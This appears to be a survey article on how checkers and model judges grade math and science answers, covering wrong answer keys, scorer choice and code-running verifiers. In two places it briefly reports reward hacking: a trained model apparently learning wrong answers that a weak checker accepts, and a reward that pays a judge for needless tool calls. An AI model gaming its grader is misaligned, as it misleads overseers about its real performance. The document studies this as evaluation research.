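Changing the checker can move a benchmark score by more than most improvements to a model. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* compares three checkers on the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B. Two of them gave the model 78.2% and 96.4%. The third, which looks only for a line beginning "Answer:", gave it 18.55%. Qwen3-8B had been told to write such a line, but it usually put its answer in a box, as it had been trained to do.

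The choice of grader can also reverse a ranking. With the grader that needs an "Answer:" line, Qwen3-14B scored 35.05%, well ahead of the smaller Qwen3-8B. With Math-Verify, it scored 94.53%, slightly behind Qwen3-8B.

Replacing string comparison with Math-Verify raised Qwen3-8B's score by 18.2 points on MATH but only 2.5 points on the 2024 AIME problems. The smaller gain on AIME makes sense because its answers are whole numbers below 1,000, which can be written in few ways.

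Grading becomes harder still when training changes the way a model writes. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* gives results for Qwen3-8B before and after training with CRISP, a method for shortening a model's reasoning:

| Grader | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, string comparison | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 |
| "Answer:" line or box, string comparison | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 |
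| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 |

The same training appears to produce a huge gain, a modest gain or a small loss, depending on the grader. CRISP taught the model to write more plainly, often with an "Answer:" line and no box. String-based graders handled this style better, but Math-Verify handled it worse because it can't extract words or undelimited LaTeX from such a line. A second pass that reads the line recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses and raised the trained model's measured accuracy to about 96.2%. The training had therefore hardly changed the model's accuracy. Using the same grader before and after training, as is usually advised, would not have revealed this.

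The largest official regrading had similarly uneven effects. When Hugging Face rescored the models in its public ranking with Math-Verify in 2025, the average model gained 61 correct answers out of 1,324. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and some models gained nearly 90 points on algebra questions, where answers are often sets or matrices. Some models rose at least 200 places in the overall ranking, although the top four stayed the same. Adding the average gain of 4.66 points to every model's score would not have changed the order.

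### Wrong reference answers

Even very simple questions can have a wrong reference answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The question says that you had 14 bags of cookies, with 28 cookies in total, and asks how many bags you have. The answer key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag, instead of 14.

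In older school-level datasets, wrong answer keys seem to be less common than bad questions. Vendrow and colleagues checked 300 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. In their detailed counts, one answer was wrong and 26 questions were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. One of these questions begins with ten stalls of cows and later mentions twenty. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a sample of 1,000 GSM8K questions. The two audits found very different rates of bad questions, probably because they used different standards for ambiguity, but both found that about 1% or less of the answers were wrong.

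Training sets can be much worse. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports an error rate of 15%, based on manual inspection, in a set of 7,000 problems compiled from other datasets. The answers were wrong for almost all the problems that looked trivial but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution, which could explain why models found them hard.

Selecting questions that a model fails therefore raises the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 2% of a dataset's reference answers are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one. If the model solves 90% of the other questions, it appears to fail 11.8 questions per hundred, and 2 of those (about 17%) have wrong reference answers. If it solves 99%, the share rises to 67%. A developer who keeps only the "hard" questions for training a strong model could end up with mostly wrong reference answers.

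Expert-written benchmarks have serious errors too. FrontierMath is a collection of math problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of problems, and Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. The 42% includes errors of any kind, so the share of wrong reference answers may be lower.

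Some questions have no answer that a checker could fairly compare with a reference. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, reviewed the 4,428 olympiad-style problems in the Omni-MATH dataset and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary answer checking. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, although the reference might just say "Yes, proven". Others depended on an image that was often missing. For one such problem, GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed the missing figure, but the judge marked the reply wrong.

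### Telling a bad key from a bad comparison

A checker can reject a right answer because the reference answer is incomplete or because the comparison fails, and studies sometimes count these errors together. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 16.4% of a model's answers marked wrong were right, and the rejections came from one or the other of these causes.

A developer can start separating the causes by giving the checker the reference answer as if it were a response. If the checker rejects it, the fault lies in the extraction or comparison. If the checker accepts it, the developer can compare the model's rejected answer with the reference another way, such as by substituting numbers. In the polygon problem, both formulas give 15 when n = 6. Agreement at several values would suggest that the comparison is faulty, and algebra could then confirm that the formulas are equivalent.

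If the answers really are different, the developer has to check them against the question. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). It is incomplete, because (9, 2) also works: 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a more general answer, all pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). This calculation doesn't prove that GPT-5's answer includes every solution, so Ballon and colleagues checked that separately with the help of several language models.

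They found this error while examining 100 cases in which two model-based judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. In 11 cases the reference was wrong or incomplete, and in three more the question was flawed. These rates don't apply to the whole dataset, because such errors are likely to show up where judges disagree. For the integer pairs, the judge that followed its instruction to trust the reference gave the wrong verdict.

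Working through every question by hand would take too long, so Vendrow and colleagues used several models to choose which ones to inspect. If the models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. If their answers differ, the question may be ambiguous. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) adds a statistical test for questions that more models get wrong than their usual accuracy would predict. If four models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss a given question is 1 in 10,000. In practice their errors aren't independent, because a hard question is hard for all of them, so a person still has to check the flagged questions.

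Agreement between models can be strong evidence that an answer is right, at least on multiple-choice questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions from the multi-subject benchmark MMLU. Of the 69 disputed answer keys, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases.

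This method can't find a wrong key that the models agree with, because nobody inspects a question when the models' answers match its key. Vendrow and colleagues therefore treat their error counts as lower bounds. The method also tends to correct errors that lower the models' scores while leaving those that raise them by giving credit for wrong answers.

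## What does running code add when the right answer is known?

Suppose a question asks how far a 2 kg mass stretches a spring with a stiffness of 49 N/m, taking g as 9.8 m/s². The reference answer is mg/k, and a response gives 0.4 m. The answers agree, because 2 × 9.8 / 49 = 0.4, but a program given only the two answers can't confirm this, because the values of m, g and k are in the question. Other comparisons involve converting kilojoules to electronvolts or checking matrices with hundreds of entries.

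A judge that runs code can take those values from the question and use a program to do the arithmetic. To see what the program adds, we have to compare this judge's results with those of language models that do the whole job in text.

### Comparison models that run no code

xVerify and CompassVerifier are language models trained for one task, which is to read a question, a reference answer and a response and give a verdict. Both can do this without writing out any reasoning.

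Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, collected responses from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, using different prompts, and people labelled all the test examples as well. To train xVerify to recognise different forms of the same answer, GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent versions of each mathematical reference answer. On mathematics questions from datasets outside the training set, the 14-billion-parameter xVerify was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for GPT-4o and 87.7% for Math-Verify. The half-billion-parameter version was right 91.9% of the time.

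In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used computation earlier, to prepare training data. A language model rewrote reference answers in up to three ways, and a symbolic algebra program checked that each version was equivalent to the original. Adding these examples raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier from 84.0% to 86.7% on the team's own benchmark. A checker can therefore gain some of the benefit of computation from its training data, even if it never runs a program.

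CompassVerifier is still weakest where answers need calculation. The 32-billion-parameter version correctly judged 96.2% of multiple-choice answers, but only 80.9% of numerical answers and 79.9% of formulas. The benchmark leaves out numerical answers with an unclear tolerance, which are probably harder to judge.

### Matrices, sets and piecewise functions

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* tests checkers on more complex answers, using a set of datasets called Principia. Its developers sampled 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model gave opposite verdicts, half in each direction. Two people labelled each case, and the 168 cases on which they agreed became the test. The paper mentions 13 model-based checkers but gives results for nine:

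| Checker | Type | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rules | 5.95% |
| CompassVerifier, 3B | Trained to compare answers | 81.55% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | Trained to compare answers | 82.74% |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | Trained to compare answers | 88.69% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | Trained to compare answers | 91.66% |
| Qwen3-4B | General-purpose | 92.26% |
| Qwen3-14B | General-purpose | 93.45% |
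| o3 | General-purpose | 94.05% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General-purpose | 94.64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 95.24% |

Math-Verify's score is a poor guide to its usual accuracy, because it disagreed with o3 on every case in the sample. Exactly one of them was right each time, so their scores must add up to 100%. Math-Verify's precision and recall imply that it accepted 88 wrong answers and rejected 70 right ones. False positives therefore occur when answers are complex, but this sample can't be used to estimate how often, because it was built to have equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement. The top scores are also very close, with GPT-OSS-120B judging only two more cases correctly than o3.

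The developers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with rewards from three of these checkers. They used two training sets: DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, and the Principia Collection, where all the answers are objects such as matrices, sets and equations. The table shows the average score on mathematics and science benchmarks, which was 13.31 before training.

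| Checker used as reward | After DeepScaleR | After Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of checker made little difference for simple answers but a large difference for complex ones. Training with general-verifier left the model worse than before, although that checker had matched human judgments on 83% of the hard cases. The model may have learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepted, as Huang and colleagues observed with another small checker.

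GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it had also produced the Principia Collection's reference answers, by taking the majority answer from eight attempts. It may match answers more easily against a key written in its own style. The trained model did improve, since the benchmark questions came from other sources, but GPT-OSS-120B's lead over Math-Verify might be smaller with someone else's answer key.

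### How CoSineVerifier reaches a verdict

*CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter judge a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The judge first decides whether it needs a tool. If it does, it writes a program or a conversion request, which runs in a sandbox isolated from other systems. The judge then reads the output and gives its verdict.

One example question asks for the exact time a block takes to slide down a movable wedge. The response gives 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds, and the reference answer is √(1604(2 + √3)/505). The judge evaluates both with a few lines of Python, gets 4.887 and 3.443, and rejects the response.

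Judging the response would have been harder if its answer had been closer to the reference. The response ignored the wedge's acceleration and then simplified its own formula incorrectly. Without the second mistake, its answer would have been 3.456, which is 0.4% away from the reference. A program can calculate that difference exactly, but the judge still has to decide whether it is too large. Under the rules in CoSineVerifier's prompt, the judge should accept answers that match after rounding to two decimal places. That rule would reject 3.456 here, but taken literally it would treat 0.001 and 0.004 as equal. The judge should also accept a number with no unit.

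The judge can also give a tool the wrong input. In another example, the response is −7.00 kJ/mol and the reference answer is 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole. The judge entered 7.0 instead of −7.0 into the converter, got 4.37 × 10²², and correctly rejected the response because the sizes differed. If the response had been −8.78 kJ/mol, the same mistake would have made it appear to match the reference, despite the wrong sign.

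### Training the judge on disagreements

Feng and colleagues started with 1.14 million responses to questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. Three models, including CompassVerifier-32B, each judged every response three times. The team kept about 63,700 responses on which the nine verdicts weren't unanimous. If more than three of the nine verdicts differed from the rest, o3 judged the response several times and its majority verdict became the label.

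This selects cases that are difficult for existing checkers, though many of them don't involve calculation. Language models sorted the errors into categories and classed 25% as calculation errors. Another 20% were failures to compare things like long sequences exactly, where code could also help. Most of the rest involved formatting, incomplete answers or other problems that a Python interpreter wouldn't solve.

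In the first, supervised stage of training, the judge learned from short examples in which a model had used a tool and reached the right verdict, along with some in which no tool was needed. The paper gives the number of examples as 29,339 in one place and 8,523 in another. Without this stage, the judge wrote faulty tool calls and often got stuck repeating them.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on 9,456 difficult examples. The judge earned 1 point for a correct verdict, plus 0.5 if it had also used a tool. It lost 0.5 for a wrong verdict reached without a tool. The total rewards were:

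| Verdict | Used a tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

In both columns, a right verdict is worth 1.5 more than a wrong one. In both rows, using a tool is worth an extra 0.5. The rule is therefore the same as

reward = 1.5 × (1 if right) + 0.5 × (1 if a tool was used) − 0.5

So the judge gets the same bonus for calling a tool on every question, even a multiple-choice question that only requires comparing two letters. Calling a tool increases the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a right verdict by more than a third. Feng and colleagues conclude that their training teaches the judge when to use tools, but this reward doesn't encourage it to save them for cases that need calculation.

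When the judge used a tool, its verdicts were right 76.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 90.0% afterwards. The judge may have become better at writing and reading programs, but the bonus may also have led it to call tools on easier cases. Suppose it first used a tool on 100 hard cases and got 77 right. If it then also used one on 130 easy cases and got them all right, its accuracy would rise to 90% with no improvement on the hard cases. Testing both versions of the judge on the same cases, with a tool call required each time, would separate the two explanations.

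### Accuracy on disputed cases

Feng and colleagues tested their judge on three benchmarks with human labels. Two come from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The ordinary VerifyBench has 2,000 responses, half of which are right. VerifyBench-Hard has 1,000 responses, chosen because five language models split three to two over them. Only 291 are right, so a checker that rejected everything would score 70.9%.

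The third benchmark, which Feng and colleagues call SCI-Bench, comes from *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,500 items from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. Models generated 30% of the responses by rewriting reference answers in other forms, for example by rearranging a formula.

| Checker | Runs code | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
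|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | No | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| o3 | No | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | No | 96.3% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| CoSineVerifier-4B | No | 95.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| CoSineVerifier-32B | No | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | Yes | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |

The judge with tools came first on all three. It wrote about 95 tokens per verdict, less than half as many as o3. But it led o3 by only half a point on the ordinary VerifyBench, so its advantage is mostly on cases where other models disagree.

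The lead of 3.2 points over o3 on VerifyBench-Hard may also depend on the prompt. Feng and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 84.6% on this benchmark and Llama-3.3-70B at 77.2%, while Yan and colleagues measured them at 72.6% and 54.7%. The trained comparison models, which come with their own prompts, scored about the same in both studies. Different prompts therefore probably explain much of the gap for GPT-4o and Llama, and a different prompt for o3 could change its score by more than 3.2 points.

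A stronger comparison is with CoSineVerifier-32B, which runs no code but which its developers trained on their own disagreement data. It scored 1.9 points lower than the judge with tools on VerifyBench-Hard. With 1,000 items, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points if the two checkers' errors are independent, so the judge's lead could be partly chance. On SCI-Bench, the judge led by 3.3 points on 2,500 items, which is harder to explain by chance.

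### How much of the gain comes from code?

The tool-using judge is a trained version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and its accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard was 7.8 points higher than the original model's. This gain combines the effects of running code and of training.

The two 4-billion-parameter CoSineVerifiers score 6.5 points apart, but tools are not the only difference between them. They started from different models and were trained on different examples. The version without tools had no reinforcement learning and gives its verdict in a single token, without reasoning first. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, removing the supervised stage, the reinforcement learning or the extra synthetic data lowered accuracy, but none of the experiments removed only the tools.

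The mix of answers in VerifyBench-Hard suggests that code doesn't explain the whole 6.5-point gain. Only 340 of its 1,000 answers are numbers or mathematical expressions. If the entire gain came from those, the tools would have to correct the verdicts on 65 more of them, or 19% of the 340. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, CompassVerifier-32B was right on about 81% of these answers, so a judge starting at that accuracy would have to get almost all of them right. Code can also help compare long strings, but 430 of the remaining 660 answers are multiple choice.

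Training without code can produce gains just as large. Zheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter checker, SCI-Verifier, to write short reasoning before its verdict. They used supervised training followed by DAPO. In their tests on SCI-Bench, it scored 85.4%, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-4B and 84.9% for GPT-5. Part of this lead may be due to the training examples coming from the same process as the benchmark.

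Feng and colleagues didn't include SCI-Verifier in their comparison. Its score of 85.4% can't be compared directly with CoSineVerifier's 89.7%, because models tested in both studies scored higher in the later one. CompassVerifier-32B, for example, rose from 78.0% to at least 85.3%.

Written reasoning doesn't always help, either. Zheng and colleagues found that it improved verdicts from models of several sizes. But when Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before judging, its accuracy rose by half a point on one test set and fell slightly on another. The cost of judging the first set rose from about $13 to $20.

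A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same cases, with the same reinforcement learning, and let only one run its calculations as code. Until someone does this, the best estimate is that running code adds a few points on disputed cases and less on ordinary ones. It should help most with calculations that are long or need many digits, where a model working in text is most likely to make mistakes.

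### Learning from other models' verdicts

CoSineVerifier scored higher than o3 even though o3 had supplied many of its training labels. This is possible because a majority vote over several o3 verdicts can be more accurate than a single verdict, and because people, not o3, labelled the benchmarks. But the vote removes only errors that vary between attempts, so if o3 makes the same mistake every time, that mistake becomes the training label.

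This is a particular problem for a judge that runs code. Code should help most when models working in text miscalculate, but the votes that produced the labels are least reliable in those cases. If the label is wrong, training penalises the judge for accepting a program's correct result. Recalculating the answer for a sample of numerical cases would show how often this happens. The method also discards every case on which the nine verdicts agreed, so it can't correct a mistake that all three models share.

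The examples for reinforcement learning are also at risk of having wrong labels. In each of four rounds, o3 wrote new cases with supposedly correct verdicts, and the team kept only the cases where the judge's verdict differed from o3's. This raises the share of wrong labels, because a correct judge's verdict differs from o3's whenever o3 is wrong.

### Using the judge as a reward

Feng and colleagues also trained another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 42,000 competition problems, changing only the checker between runs. CoSineVerifier led to the best results, with improvements of 1.7 to 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and 1.8 to 6.0 points on AIME 2025. Math-Verify did worse than the model-based checkers.

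Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 1.7 points is about half a problem. The team averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise in measuring a trained model, but results can also vary between training runs with the same checker. The larger gains are better evidence that the choice of checker matters.

A checker doesn't need to run code to provide a better training reward than Math-Verify. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base using different checkers to provide the reward. The trained model scored 8.9% on AIME 2024 with Math-Verify, 21.2% with CompassVerifier, and 19.8% with Qwen3-14B, which had no special training as a checker.

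## What does running code add when the right answer is not known?

Without a reference answer, a judge can solve the problem again, look for mistakes in the response, or write a program that tests the answer against the question. Running code makes these judges more accurate on calculating and counting, but much of the improvement that studies report comes from training and from checking methodically.

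### The loop

A tool-executing judge works in rounds. In each round it writes some reasoning and a short program, an interpreter runs the program, and the judge reads the output before it continues. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, write round k as

(rₖ, cₖ) ~ J(x, sₖ₋₁),  oₖ = I(cₖ),  sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + rₖ + cₖ + oₖ

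Here x is the question with the response, and J is the judge, which writes reasoning r and code c. The interpreter I runs the code and returns an output o. Each round adds r, c and o to the record s, and the loop ends when the judge gives a verdict.

For example, a question might ask for all real solutions of √(x + 7) = x − 5, and a response might give 2 and 9, found by squaring both sides. The judge writes a program that evaluates both sides of the original equation. At x = 9 both sides are 4, but at x = 2 the left side is 3 and the right side is −3. The judge rejects the response because 2 is not a solution.

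If the response had given only 9, this program would have found nothing wrong, but the question asks for all solutions, so the judge would need a second round to check that none was missing. Any solution must also satisfy the squared equation, x² − 11x + 18 = 0, so the judge can have a program solve that equation and test each root in the original one. The roots are 2 and 9, and 2 fails, so 9 is the only solution.

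Code can test an answer without a key in several ways:

- substitute a solution back into the equation
- recompute a step, such as an integral
- enumerate small cases and compare the counts with a formula
- check a condition stated in the question, such as that the answer is a prime below 100

Failing one of these tests is usually much stronger evidence than passing it. For example, the lines joining n points on a circle's edge divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5, if no three lines cross at one point. A program that tested only these cases would agree with the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹, but for six points the formula gives 32 and the true count is 31.

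A passed test shows only that the answer has the property tested. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple mathematics checker that extracts the numerical equalities from a solution and checks each one. A solution can pass this check if its arithmetic is correct, even if it calculates the wrong quantity. A judge that writes its own program can make this problem worse if its code repeats the solver's misreading of the question.

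### Scoring one response or comparing several

Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge, a model with versions of 4 and 8 billion parameters, to judge responses without a reference answer in three ways. In pointwise judging, it scores one response from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two responses, and in listwise judging, it picks the best of three or more.

Comparing responses is easier than scoring them one at a time. On pairs of responses to MATH problems, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge picked the right one 94.0% of the time when it saw both. When it scored them separately, the right one came out ahead 88.0% of the time, counting ties as half. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) offers a likely reason. When judges rate single responses without a reference, their scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale because most responses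 look good in isolation.

Neither percentage gives a false positive rate. A judge that scores a right answer 9 and a wrong one 8 has ordered the pair correctly, but it would accept both at a threshold of 7. To mark a single response right or wrong, a developer would have to choose a threshold and measure the errors again.

### Training a judge to use code

TIR-Judge's reward has three parts. The first is 1 if the judge prefers the right response and 0 otherwise. The second requires the correct output format. The third requires that the judge's programs run without errors and that it calls the interpreter at most three times. The total is

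reward = (1 if the preference is right) × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 if format and tool use are both acceptable))

TIR-Judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct preference if its output meets all the other requirements, 0.1 if it doesn't, and 0 for a wrong preference. Unlike CoSineVerifier, it gets no bonus for calling a tool. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, it meets the format requirement only if it doesn't use the interpreter.

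Xu and colleagues trained the judge on about 26,000 examples from mathematics, coding, general reasoning, instruction following and chat. The judge needs no reference answers in use, but they labelled many of the mathematics responses in its training data by comparing them with reference answers using Math-Verify. If Math-Verify rejected a right answer because of how it was written, the judge could have been trained on a pair in which both responses were right but one was labelled wrong.

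Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the judge. For TIR-Judge-Distill, Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model with code execution, produced about 10,000 worked judgments that reached the right preference. The judge was trained to imitate these and then trained with reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero was trained without a teacher model, starting with reinforcement learning. It then produced four judgments for each prompt, and the researchers kept one that was right and whose code ran without errors, preferring short judgments with few tool calls. They trained the original model on the judgments they kept, applied reinforcement learning again, and repeated the cycle.

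### How much of TIR-Judge's gain comes from code?

The table gives pairwise accuracy on the MATH pairs and the average over all five tasks in the same benchmark, PPE Correctness. The other tasks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, programming and instruction following. RM-R1 and RRM are judges that other teams trained to reason in text.

| Judge | Runs code | MATH pairs | Five-task average |
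|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 80.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with an interpreter, untrained | Yes | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill, 8B | Yes | 90.4% | 73.0% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | Yes | 94.0% | 75.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill, 7B | No | 91.2% | 66.9% |
| RRM, 32B | No | 94.3% | 75.3% |

Giving Qwen3-8B an interpreter without training it raised its MATH score by five points, but it lost about as much on other tasks, so its average hardly changed. Training then added much more, but it could have improved the judge's reasoning in text as well as its code. RRM, a text-only judge with four times as many parameters, matched the trained judge on MATH, and RM-R1, a text-only judge with 7 billion parameters, came within three points. Qwen3-8B was also an easy model to beat, because Xu and colleagues ran it with its long "thinking" mode switched off.

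TIR-Judge-Zero's average is slightly higher than RRM's only because of instruction following, where it leads by 80.8% to 60.2%. On the other four tasks, RRM averages 79.0% and TIR-Judge-Zero 74.5%. Instruction-following questions include requirements such as writing a letter in capitals with at least 40 Os. A program can count the Os exactly. In one example, Qwen3-8B counted 23 Os in a response that contained 58.

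Xu and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning on the same data with code execution disabled, a comparison that is missing for judges with a reference answer. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This is good evidence that code itself helps with reasoning. But some of the rise from 80.2% to 94.0% may be due to the training, which the text-only judge also received.

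TIR-Judge-Zero beat TIR-Judge-Distill on both measures without needing a teacher. But its reinforcement learning took 23 hours, compared with 8.5 for TIR-Judge-Distill, so the extra training may explain some of its lead.

TIR-Judge-Zero also did well at listwise judging in mathematics, where the judge has to find one good response among several. It scored 84.1% on the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, compared with 74.9% for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4. Across all subjects in that test, Claude Opus 4 scored higher, with 76.5% compared with 73.4% for TIR-Judge-Zero.

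### Choosing among sampled answers

In best-of-N selection, a judge chooses one of N sampled answers. Xu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and had the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero pick one of the 16. The table shows how many problems each method got right.

| Model that wrote the answers | One answer | Majority vote | Judge, pointwise | Judge, pairwise |
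|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| R1-Distill-0528-8B | 23 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen-3-32B-Think | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |

The pairwise judge helped the two weaker models a great deal, because their right answers were often in the minority. It did not help the two stronger models, whose majority answer was already right on most problems. Some of the gain for the weaker models may also come from the judge solving the problems itself rather than checking the models' answers.

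The pointwise judge did much worse on Qwen-2.5-32B's answers. Xu and colleagues broke ties for the top score by majority vote, so a judge that gives many responses the same high score adds little to a plain majority vote.

### Orderly checking without Python

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, built a judge that checks each solution twice. A forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the ones before it. A backward agent starts from the final answer and works out what must be true for it to be correct, which can expose a condition in the question that the solution ignored. Each agent first lists the checks to make, then works through them with up to three calls to Python, and then gives a verdict. A solution's score is the average probability that the two agents assign to the word "True".

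The same model, Qwen3-4B, acts as both agents. It was trained on 15,000 examples of successful checking, then with GRPO on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. To test it, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 128 solutions to each problem and had different judges choose among them.

On 500 MATH problems, the new judge's choices were right 79.0% of the time. The paper emphasises its 25.2-point lead over Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, a reward model that gives a single score without written reasoning. But Qwen3-4B reached 72.4% as a text-only judge before this training, so the method added 6.6 points. The comparison does not include majority voting, which would have required less computation than any of the methods tested.

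Zhang and colleagues then removed Python and kept the rest of the procedure. The table shows accuracy when the judge chooses among 32 or 128 solutions, on MATH and on questions from China's 2023 college entrance exam, the Gaokao.

| Judge | MATH, 32 | MATH, 128 | Gaokao, 32 | Gaokao, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.60% | 72.40% | 52.20% | 51.94% |
| New judge without Python | 73.20% | 77.40% | 51.95% | 55.06% |
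| New judge with Python | 73.80% | 79.00% | 54.54% | 57.40% |

With 128 solutions to choose from, the judge gained 6.6 points on MATH with Python and 5.0 without it. On the Gaokao, it gained 5.5 points with Python and 3.1 without it. The 1.6-point difference on MATH amounts to eight problems out of 500. With 32 solutions to choose from on the Gaokao, the judge improved the score only when it had Python. Differences this small vary from test to test, but planning and checking in two directions usually contributed more than running code.

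The judge also ran slightly more programs when its verdict was right (1.60 on average) than when it was wrong (1.34). At least half of its wrong verdicts involved no code. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that code helps. It could also be that some problems are hard for the judge to turn into a program, and that it is wrong more often on those.

### Checking each step of a derivation

A judge can also assess each step of a solution. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to analyse a step in words, write Python to test it, read the output and mark the step right or wrong. In *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025) applied the method to questions about tables and trained a second model on the same data without the code stage. On four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model with code judged steps correctly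 78 to 91% of the time, 6 to 10 percentage points more than the text-only model.

Tang and colleagues also looked at 60 steps where adding code had changed the verdict, and found that the new verdict was right in 43 and wrong in 17. Code helped most with counting, summing and looking up particular cells. The errors often came from programs that read the wrong row or printed most of the table.

A judge that was better at assessing steps didn't always choose better answers. On two datasets it had not trained on, it chose the right answer 53% and 60% of the time, while a majority vote was right 56% and 62% of the time. Tang and colleagues averaged the scores of all the steps, so a solution with many correct but irrelevant steps could score highly.

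Theoretical physics seems well suited to step checking because its derivations are long and full of algebra. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested step checking on TPBench, a set of original problems from undergraduate to research level. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem. The same model then checked each distinct solution step by step, writing SymPy scripts for the calculations where it could and comparing their output with the solution's claims. On average, it split a solution into 8.2 steps and used a script for 83% of them.

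Gao and colleagues report percentages, but the number of problems is more informative because the sets are so small. In the table, the simple judge is the same model asked, without scripts, whether a solution is correct. The last column gives the number of problems with at least one correct solution among the 50, the most that any method of choosing could get right.

| Model | Problems | Simple judge | Majority vote | SymPy checker | Best possible |
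|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| o4-mini-high | 25 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36 | 3 | 14 | 18 | 24 |

The paper highlights Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on the hardest level, where the SymPy checker got six of 11 problems right (54.5%) and the vote got four (36.4%). On the next level down, the vote got 11 right and the checker ten. On 20 hard AIME problems, both methods scored 80% with Gemini 2.5. So the evidence that the checker beats a vote is weak for the strongest model and somewhat better for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

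The checker's lead over the simple judge is larger, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain comes from rechecking individual steps and some from the scripts. Nobody ran the step-by-step procedure without SymPy.

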